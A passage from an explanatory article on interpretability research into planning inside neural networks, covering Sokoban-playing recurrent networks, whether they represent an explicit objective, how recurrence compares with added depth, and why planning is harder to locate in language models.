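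This is good evidence that partial plans compete inside the network, which is a simple form of search. Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an explicitly represented objective, and the evidence for that is weaker. A route's strength depends on when it connects, whether it meets a wall and which direction it takes, since "down" has an advantage over "right". Researchers can observe these influences and alter some of them, but they haven't found a separate objective to read or replace.

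### Recurrence and later work

A network can represent a plan without recurrence. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a non-recurrent network, and a probe predicted its box movements almost as well as the DRC's. The non-recurrent network develops its plan from layer to layer and has to start again after every move, so it can't benefit from waiting.

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared recurrent and non-recurrent networks that used roughly equal compute per step on Sokoban. At the smallest budget, the best recurrent network had four layers and earned more reward than the best non-recurrent one, which had eight. Across budgets, recurrent networks stopped improving at two to four layers, while non-recurrent ones could still improve at 16 layers when the budget was large. This fits the idea that recurrence lets a network reuse a few layers for many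 planning steps. But the comparison measured only performance, so it doesn't establish whether the deeper networks contain duplicate planning mechanisms.

Language models may be harder to study in this way. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) points out that the Sokoban networks were trained for planning, whereas language models learn mainly to predict text. In its experiments on open language models, methods based on directions in the residual stream worked for recalling facts but failed for planning. Sparse features and attention-head routing were more useful for studying planned rhymes.
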